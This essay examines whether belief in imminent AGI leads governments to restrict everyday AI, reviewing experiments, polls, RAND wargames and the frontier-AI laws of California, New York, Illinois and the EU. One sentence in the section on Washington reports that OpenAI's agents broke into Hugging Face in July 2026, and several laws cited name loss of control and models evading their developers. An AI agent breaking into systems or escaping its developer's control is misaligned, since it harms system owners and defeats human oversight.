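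## What belief in near AGI does to attention and opinion

Many critics of the AI industry think talk of AGI usually leaves everyday AI with too little regulation. A government that bans superintelligence, for example, may still do nothing about a hiring tool that rejects people unfairly. These critics say AGI draws attention away from bias, working conditions, copyright and the market power of a few companies, and that the race to build it becomes a reason to remove rules.

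These critics agree that belief in imminent AGI shifts attention, but they expect it to lead governments to neglect everyday AI rather than impose draconian limits on it. Both predictions could be right about different rules, because a government can license frontier models and leave hiring tools alone.

### The distraction charge

The charge of distraction became prominent in 2023, when officials in Washington and London were discussing whether AI could wipe out humanity. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, recounts that *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later, the Washington Post quoted people who thought the worriers were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. Mueller's complaint that the idea of AGI "distracts" digital governance is a version of this charge.

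The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, gives perhaps the fullest version of this argument. It says companies constantly promise that AGI is almost here, which gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens. AGI also becomes a reason to tolerate the harm AI does now. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed AI's harm to the climate because he doubts that people will ever coordinate to solve climate change. On this reasoning, AGI is the best hope of solving it, so the world needs more data centres. The institute adds that fear of extinction has narrowed the policy debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down.

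The institute's evidence is mostly statements by company leaders, along with an interview with Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden's White House on AI, and President Trump's January 2025 order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The interview and the order show that both administrations promoted American AI and that at least one senior adviser took AGI seriously, but not that either administration would have regulated hiring tools if nobody had mentioned AGI, since governments also want economic growth and military strength. The institute itself gives the example of the Reagan administration, which spent a billion dollars on a programme to advance AI in the 1980s, before "AGI" was a common term, partly because it hoped for new military capabilities and was anxious about Japan.

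The institute also blames arguments about existential risk for increasingly aggressive export controls. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's side that fear of powerful AI has led to restrictions, but it thinks there are too few domestic restrictions on everyday AI.

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, warns policymakers about six traps that he and his co-authors described in an earlier paper. Two concern everyday uses. "Generality debt" is the habit of postponing difficult decisions in the hope that a general system will solve the problem later. "Normalized exclusion" means the people AGI would affect have little say in it. Labour unions, for instance, have contributed little to the discussion, even though most people agree AGI is supposed to transform work.

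Salvaggio's main evidence that policymakers have been misled is a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was only about current approaches, so a researcher who expected somebody to invent a better one within two years could have given the same answer. The survey also dates from early 2025, and AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected. More importantly, the distraction charge doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. A government could neglect unfair hiring when AGI was near, or regulate hiring well while wrongly expecting AGI next year.

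*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the most theoretical version of this argument. Ordinary hype concerns a particular product, and people are disappointed when the product fails. Deep hype is a promise that a technology will transform civilization at some undefined time, so nobody can check it now. Promoters can describe AGI as imminent when they want investment and light regulation, and as decades away when somebody asks for results.

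This would explain how belief in AGI could survive many failed predictions of its arrival. However, the evidence is a selection of statements by AGI's promoters, who ask for very different things. Altman warned American senators about the dangers in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. Ben Goertzel, an early promoter of the idea of AGI, openly opposes regulating it. Belsunces Gonçalves interprets all of this as an elite seeking control over the future of technology. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if calls for regulation and opposition to it both count as support.

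### Whether stories about extinction reduce concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim in its title on the public. The experiments ran in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

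Participants in the main groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms, and another about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

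The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. A dash means that the article reports no such result.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
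| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they also calculated corrected p-values. An asterisk marks the results that remained significant at the usual 5% level after correction.

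The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. They mostly didn't reduce worry about immediate harm, and in the first study they slightly increased it. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

The exception is the −0.42 in the second study, which fits the distraction charge. It just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third study didn't reproduce it, so chance is the most likely explanation. But half the participants in the second study were British and none in the third were, so a difference between the countries could also explain it.

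Commentators disagree about how much the experiments settle. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says that questions about official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

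The cautious reading is better. A participant can give high ratings to both extinction and biased hiring, because one rating doesn't limit the other. A legislative committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose, and so does a regulator with ten investigators. The charge is mainly about such choices, which an experiment on headlines can't reproduce. Reading five headlines is also different from hearing about AGI every week for two years, as an official might.

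The experiments found little sign that voters care less about bias after reading about extinction. If they did, politicians would have less reason to act on bias. Any neglect of everyday harms therefore probably has to come from politicians, officials, funders or companies. The same result counts against the critics who expect draconian limits, because their argument also requires catastrophe to displace present harms as the first concern, which doesn't seem to happen among the public.

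### Whether a nearer date makes people want more rules

Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger people read about. To test the effect of believing that AGI is near, a study would have to vary how soon people are told it will arrive.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, came close to testing how belief in near AGI affects opinion. Its abstract describes an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no date. Shorter timelines generally didn't increase worry about losing jobs or support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Combined, the three groups given a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

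This is the best available evidence on the causal claim as it applies to the public. Limits on automation restrict an ordinary use of AI, because they would stop an employer from giving work such as a clerk's drafting to a machine. If belief in near AGI made people want such limits, support for them should have been higher among the people who read about 2026, but it wasn't noticeably higher.

However, the experiment could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divided people evenly, the difference between two groups would have had a margin of error of

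1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 610) ≈ 0.056

or about 5.6 percentage points. An increase of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed. In a close vote that would matter, though it would hardly be a wave of demand for harsh rules.

A bigger difficulty is that the texts may not have changed what people believed. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants hardly revised their expectations about when job losses would come. Only the 2060 text significantly increased worry about losing work, perhaps because people found the earlier dates hard to believe. The experiment therefore shows that telling people AGI is near has little effect on their policy views, but it is much weaker evidence about what they would want if they became convinced.

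The texts also described unemployment. People who read that AI will take jobs from teachers and nurses may think of retraining rather than the licences and bans they might consider if they read that it could kill everyone. No published experiment seems to have presented AGI as a possible catastrophe, varied its expected date, and then asked about regulation.

Fear of catastrophe may not mobilize people very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced sustained public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for their view that messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health raise more concern. They want to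 help campaigners mobilize the public, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

If they are right, belief in AGI could lead indirectly to limits on everyday AI. A campaigner who fears extinction, and who learns that voters care more about teenagers' mental health, might campaign for restrictions on companion chatbots (products that simulate a friend or partner). The restrictions would then exist partly because the campaigner believed in AGI, even if most of their supporters had never thought about it. This would be very hard to detect in an opinion poll, because supporters would truthfully give mental health as their reason.

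### What the polls ask

A poll can show how many people want rules for advanced AI, but usually not why they want them. Who pays for the poll also matters.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stronger oversight, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Most of the policy questions made respondents choose between approaches to regulating advanced AI, each paired with the strongest objection to it. This is better than asking whether AI should be safe, since almost everyone would give the same answer. But AIPI still decided which objections were strongest, and a forced choice can make people who have never considered a question appear to have an opinion on it.

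The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.1 points, and the institute's figure is presumably larger because the answers were weighted to match the population. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that people who join online survey panels, and are comfortable answering strangers' questions online, think differently about technology from people who don't.

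The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, has asked Americans in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey when they expect advanced AI. The institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that the typical respondent expected AI to become general soon, and to reach human-level ability and then superhuman intelligence shortly afterwards.

The order of these answers is odd, because AGI as usually defined would already match human ability. Respondents apparently had something less impressive in mind. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* explains that the researchers left the terms undefined because they wanted to record how people understood them. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift even experts' estimates by 10 to 15 years. So members of the public who say that general AI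 is near may mean slightly better chatbots.

If much of the public already thinks AGI is near in some sense, that could also help explain Menon and Zhang's result. Reading that transformative AI will arrive in 2030 may not change the mind of someone who already expected it by then.

Changes over time look more favourable to the claim that expecting AGI soon leads people to support bans. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* reports that between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner, and their support for banning technologies related to it rose. But ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and could have caused both changes, since many people used a capable chatbot for the first time in those years and news coverage of AI's dangers grew considerably. Sentience, the capacity to have experiences, is also different from general ability, and a person might want to ban sentient AI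 because it could suffer, without being afraid of it.

The same survey contains some evidence that people distinguish between kinds of AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that participants were more concerned about sentient AI than about AI in general. This is a modest reason to doubt that people who fear an advanced system will automatically fear a translation app.

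Another analysis of AIMS data, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), examines who supports slowing AI development and banning certain advanced technologies. Its predictors include trust in government, AI companies and AI itself, as well as how risky people think AI is. They don't include when people expect AGI, and the policies don't include limits on everyday uses. This gap is common. A person may want frontier models to need government approval but be happy for a housing association to draft its letters with AI, or may want AI banned from hiring while thinking AGI is a fantasy.

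In a better experiment, researchers would persuade one group that AGI is likely within a few years and another that it is decades away, check that their beliefs had changed, and ask both groups about both kinds of rule. The arguments in this dispute imply different results.

| View | Support for rules on frontier models if AGI seems near | Support for limits on everyday uses if AGI seems near |
|---|---|---|
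| Belief in near AGI makes people want sweeping limits | Rises | Rises |
| Precaution can stay confined to the most powerful systems | Rises | Stays the same |
| AGI distracts from present harms | Could rise or fall | Falls |
| People's policy views barely respond to timelines | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Menon and Zhang's result fits the last row best, though they asked only about unemployment and its remedies. The result for frontier models might well differ.

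Even the ideal experiment couldn't rule out every version of the claim about draconian limits. Voters could intend a licence for frontier models to affect only five companies, but the licence could still delay the translation service they use.

### What officials recommend when AGI seems months away

A government might react to near AGI even if the public doesn't. Since 2024, several exercises have asked policymakers and specialists to imagine that situation. RAND's series is the most detailed, and its players have included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 sessions of about two hours each, which used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Those figures imply about 13 players per session.

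According to RAND, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players agree on what to recommend.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first received intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold, claimed this was AGI, and wanted direct government support.

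The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they understood AGI to be. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan count bypassing normal lawmaking as one of the three marks of an extraordinary intervention, so this is some support for their fear that belief in near AGI encourages governments to take exceptional powers.

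But the players largely wanted to use those powers to build AI faster. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried more about safety than about China were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. In Predd and colleagues' summary, neither group's main recommendations included limits on everyday uses of AI.

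This fits the AI Now Institute's account of a race in which the government helps companies, but it fits the draconian account less well, at least for ordinary users. Someone who lives near a new power station might notice the looser energy rules, but someone using a chatbot to write a letter would not.

The exercises can't establish that a player's definition of AGI caused the recommendation, because RAND didn't assign different definitions to different players. A player who already distrusted China might see AGI as a decisive weapon and also want an aggressive response. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still disagree, because they have different values, constraints and attitudes to risk. For example, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently.

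The scenario probably also influenced the results, since players who hear first about a Chinese programme are likely to think about China. In another RAND scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions of it with 119 participants. Officials playing this scenario have an obvious reason to discuss what AI models should be allowed to tell people about viruses, a subject much closer to what an ordinary user might ask about. To test whether belief in near AGI leads to draconian limits, researchers would need to give similar groups the same emergency, tell only some of them that AGI was near, and record whether those groups proposed tighter limits on the public's use of AI.

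## What laws passed with advanced AI in mind restrict

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the developers of frontier AI models, and the European Union has imposed duties for general-purpose models. California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill is the critics' best American evidence, because people who feared superhuman AI helped bring it forward and it needed only the governor's signature to become law.

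### The fears behind SB 1047

The bill doesn't mention AGI. Its findings, archived online in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), warn that AI without proper human control could help people create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and mount cyberattacks. The committee papers discuss longer-term fears more openly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version, calls regulation "especially urgent" because many people see existential risks in unfettered AI. It quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, which raised the question of whether we should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and cited OpenAI's statement on AGI. It also quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement that preventing extinction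 from AI should be a global priority. The Center's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and a journalist quoted in From the New World's *Need to Know* thought the Center's head, Dan Hendrycks, was mainly concerned about superhuman AI.

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, gave a more modest reason for its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest models at the time had probably used about a tenth of that, and tests suggested that they weren't yet dangerous but showed warning signs, so he thought it prudent to test anything much larger. Someone who didn't expect AGI until 2080 could accept this reasoning. Belief that AI could be dangerous therefore helped to produce the bill, and some of its backers feared something like superintelligence. But nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that legislators had to believe AGI was near to vote for it.

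The early version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks, which is a fixed-capability trigger. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could tell what the second test meant, and the committee's staff agreed it was unclear. The final bill dropped that test and covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the FLOP threshold. Lowering the cost threshold would have required a new law, as thezvi, a supporter of the bill, pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047*.

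Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and could not have released it if the risk of that was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

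These duties come fairly close to a licence. The main difference is that the developer would have decided whether the model was safe enough, without needing an official's approval first.

Under the bill, a small firm that adapted somebody else's model would have had no duties as a developer unless it spent more than $10 million on the adaptation. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care over copies of its model, including copies that other people had combined with their own software. A company that published its parameters could hardly supervise those copies, so the bill gave it a reason to hesitate before publishing. Hobbyists who run open models at home were therefore the most likely to lose out. Other users would have noticed the bill only if a developer held a model back or shut one down. A full shutdown would have stopped every copy under the developer's control,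 including the one behind the housing association's letter-writing product.

### Newsom's objection about basic functions

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, which is the fourth link in the critics' chain. He wanted the rules to depend on whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also feared that a law about only the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

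Wiener replied that Newsom was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and his staff repeated that the bill covered only systems costing over $100 million to train. But both of Newsom's criticisms can be true, because a size threshold can be too broad and too narrow at once, as the Chamber of Commerce had argued in the spring.

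thezvi gave a better reply in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a blog post published soon after the veto. He pointed out that the bill governed whether a model was safe to release and didn't restrict its functions. After release, the model's users had no further duties. He expected rules about uses to be much harder on everyday AI, since everybody who deploys a model would have to comply with them. He also quoted Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and shares this worry. Ball's example is one of Newsom's own executive orders, which requires companies that want state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

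The reply is right that the paperwork would have fallen on the developer. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had nothing to file. Newsom was right that the developer's duties did not depend on how the model was used, so the model behind the shop's chatbot would have needed the same tests as one that helped to run a power station. But one set of tests would have covered every product built on the model, and would probably have cost little compared with the $100 million already spent on training. The shop would have had a real grievance if the developer had withheld the model because it judged the risk of mass casualties unreasonable, but avoiding that risk seems more important than the shop's loss.

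Newsom agreed with Wiener that California cannot wait for a major disaster before it acts, but he vetoed SB 1047 and refused to attach the controls to the model. Democrats on the House of Representatives' science committee had objected that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks", according to From the New World. Newsom wrote that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills about specific, known risks from AI.

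### California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, would lead the group. Its final report strongly emphasized transparency, and Wiener rebuilt his proposal around it (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

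The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't mention AGI either. But fear of runaway AI is part of the law's stated motive. It lists "loss of control" as a danger alongside hacking and biological attacks, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Legislators may also avoid a word like AGI because it would invite ridicule, so its absence proves little about whether they had AGI in mind.

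The heavier duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from models they use internally. They may not punish employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. All developers above the computation threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger.

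The law doesn't let the state block a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The most restrictive part may be the requirement that a company follow its own plan. A company that has promised not to release models above some level of danger now breaks the law if it releases one. But the company chose to make that promise, and it can change the plan if it publishes its reasons.

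A startup with less revenue that trained a frontier model would have to publish a short report covering, among other things, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A firm that only builds on another company's model isn't a frontier developer, because it hasn't used the required amount of computation itself. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the definitions seem to achieve that.

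SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from other sources. Developers therefore have no reason under this law to make their models refuse a student's question about viruses if a textbook answers it. They may still do so out of caution or fear of bad publicity.

### New York and Illinois

New York repeated the pattern. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million in computation to train. That version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but got the legislature to agree to amend it. She objected, in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the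 bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, replaced much of its text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

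Two legislatures have voted for something close to a ban on releasing dangerous models, and both governors blocked it. Both said the bills were too broad and later signed transparency laws. Fear of catastrophe led legislators to pass the stricter bills but did not persuade the governors to accept them. If either governor had been more frightened, that state would have a stricter law.

Illinois went a little further than the other two in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call this the first such requirement in the country (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Parts of the law take effect in January 2027, but the safety plans and audits are not required until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said she wanted safeguards in place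 "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Her motive was plainly precautionary, but the law mostly requires paperwork from very large companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. They may have done so because the duties were tolerable and resembled what they already did. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before the law required it. Companies sometimes support rules because they expect their rivals to find compliance harder, but that is less likely here because the smallest rivals are exempt.

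Wiener's vetoed bill required an audit, SB 53 didn't, and Illinois brought the requirement back nine months after SB 53 became law. Legislators have begun to add duties again, as people who fear a slippery slope would predict, but so far the duties apply to the same few companies.

### Europe's plan to treat text generators as high-risk

The European debate came closer to what the critics describe. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI mainly by use. It classed tools for hiring or credit scoring as high-risk, so their providers would have to manage risks, keep detailed documentation and allow for human oversight. General-purpose AI has no single intended use, so the draft barely dealt with it.

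EU governments tried to close that gap in December 2022. Their version of the Act would have applied high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later, to any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose. Providers could avoid these requirements by ruling out all such uses. In February 2023, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, proposed adding systems that write complex text without human oversight to the high-risk list, Politico reported the following month.

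Either proposal could have burdened everyday AI heavily. Anyone can use a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, so the governments' version might have covered the system behind nearly every writing tool. The Parliament's version would arguably have exempted a clerk who read each AI-written letter before sending it, but it might not have exempted a firm that sent automatic replies to customers. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the Parliament, objected that the amendment would make many harmless activities high-risk.

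Belief in AGI had little to do with the EU AI Act's coverage of general-purpose AI. The governments wanted to share responsibility fairly between suppliers, since a small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model can't inspect that model. Benifei and Tudorache wanted to stop ChatGPT from mass-producing disinformation. The Future of Life Institute, which fears superintelligence, had lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. But the AI Now Institute, which distrusts promises of AGI, also argued for covering it, so support did not depend on believing in AGI.

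Alarm about very powerful AI reached the Parliament in the spring of 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published its letter. Benifei, Tudorache and several colleagues replied that they shared some of the letter's concerns, though not its more alarmist claims, and promised rules specifically for foundation models, the large models on which many products run. The Parliament's position that June contained such rules and dropped an earlier plan to treat text generators as high-risk. That plan, which predated the alarm, had threatened everyday uses the most. The rules became narrower after the alarm, but fear of powerful AI may not explain the change, because Voss and others had already attacked the earlier plan.

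Since August 2025, the final Act has imposed two levels of duties on providers of general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, give the firms that build on them the information they need, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Its preamble lists the risks legislators had in mind, including loss of control and models that copy themselves, as well as bias and disinformation.

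The Act probably helps small firms more than it hinders them on this point, because it entitles them to documentation from their suppliers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that adapts a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation, which few firms could afford for a large model.

But the Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, a power that none of the three American states has. A recall would affect every product built on the model, including harmless ones. Of the powers in these enacted laws, this comes closest to what the critics fear, although the Commission would need to judge the step necessary and appropriate, and providers can challenge the decision in court.

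### Laws that do restrict everyday uses

The clearest restrictions on everyday AI are in other laws. A year before Illinois passed its frontier law, SB 315, it banned companies from offering AI as a therapist. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but may not let it conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions by itself. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The law's stated purpose is to ensure that people who seek therapy get it from somebody qualified. People in Illinois who want to talk to an AI therapist lose an option because of this ban, not because of SB 315.

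California enacted a milder law on companion chatbots in October 2025. Operators must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. The law was mainly a response to the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. ZwillGen (2025) describes state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions as a separate strand of legislation from those on frontier models.

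California has also banned employers from leaving the decision to fire somebody entirely to AI. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill with the same aim in 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would apply to businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". He had made nearly the same complaint about SB 1047, although the 2025 bill regulated how AI was used, as he had recommended in 2024.

The EU's AI Act has also banned some uses outright since February 2025, including social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, systems that infer people's emotions at work or at school. A ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented, and on child sexual abuse material, applies from December 2, 2026. The Act's broader duties for high-risk uses such as hiring begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, under amendments that came into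 force in July 2026.

The high-risk rules address Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the scanned page. They exempt a system on the high-risk list if it performs only a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile people, and the preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. An employer that uses AI only to convert paper CVs into searchable files should therefore be exempt, but one that uses it to rank applicants isn't.

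China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft focused largely on emotional dependence and would have required providers to interrupt users after two hours of continuous use and bring in a human if a user threatened suicide. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk systems focuses on algorithmic discrimination, as Alston & Bird explain.

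AGI plays no visible part in the official reasons for any of these measures. The Commission proposed most of the European ones 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and a chatbot can encourage a teenager to harm himself without having general intelligence. Some supporters may have had longer-term fears that they didn't mention. But the laws that forbid or interrupt ordinary activities address harms that people had already seen or could easily imagine, so a government that thought AGI impossible would have had the same reasons to pass them.

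### Alarm without law in Washington

The federal government has mostly tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A month later, the Justice Department announced a task force to bring these challenges, according to Alston & Bird.

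OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by September the heads of the leading companies were publicly discussing a slower pace. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

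The accord fits poorly with the claim that belief in imminent AGI leads to draconian limits, because its title names superintelligence but it doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI. The government took the subject seriously enough to hold a signing ceremony, then left the companies to supervise themselves. California made frameworks compulsory after companies had adopted them voluntarily, and Congress could do the same with these audits, but the duties would still fall on six very large companies.

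### The laws compared

The table gives each measure's position in December 2026.

| Law | Stated motive | Trigger | Who is covered | Effect on everyday uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, AI acting with little oversight | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train | Developers; operators of large computing clusters | None, since it failed; could have delayed or stopped a model and discouraged open release |
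| California SB 53 (in force) | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | Almost none |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Transparency and serious risks from frontier models | Close to California's | Frontier developers | Almost none |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Preventing a catastrophe | Close to California's | Mainly large frontier developers | Almost none |
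| EU duties for general-purpose models (in force) | Responsibility along the supply chain; systemic risks, including loss of control | Generality; stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Model providers | Little at present; a recall would affect every product on the model |
| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) and bans (mostly in force) | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Use | Providers and deployers | Direct: some uses banned, others with heavy duties |
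| Illinois therapy law (in force) | Protecting patients | Use | Anyone offering therapy | Direct: bans AI therapy |
| California companion chatbot law (in force) | Protecting users, especially minors | Type of product | Chatbot operators | Direct but mild: notices and reminders |
| California ban on firing by AI alone | Protecting workers | Use | Employers | Direct: a person must take part in the decision |
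| China's rules on human-like services (in force) | Emotional dependence and users' safety | Type of product | Service providers | Direct: changes how companions behave |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Safety of superintelligence | Signature | Six companies | None |

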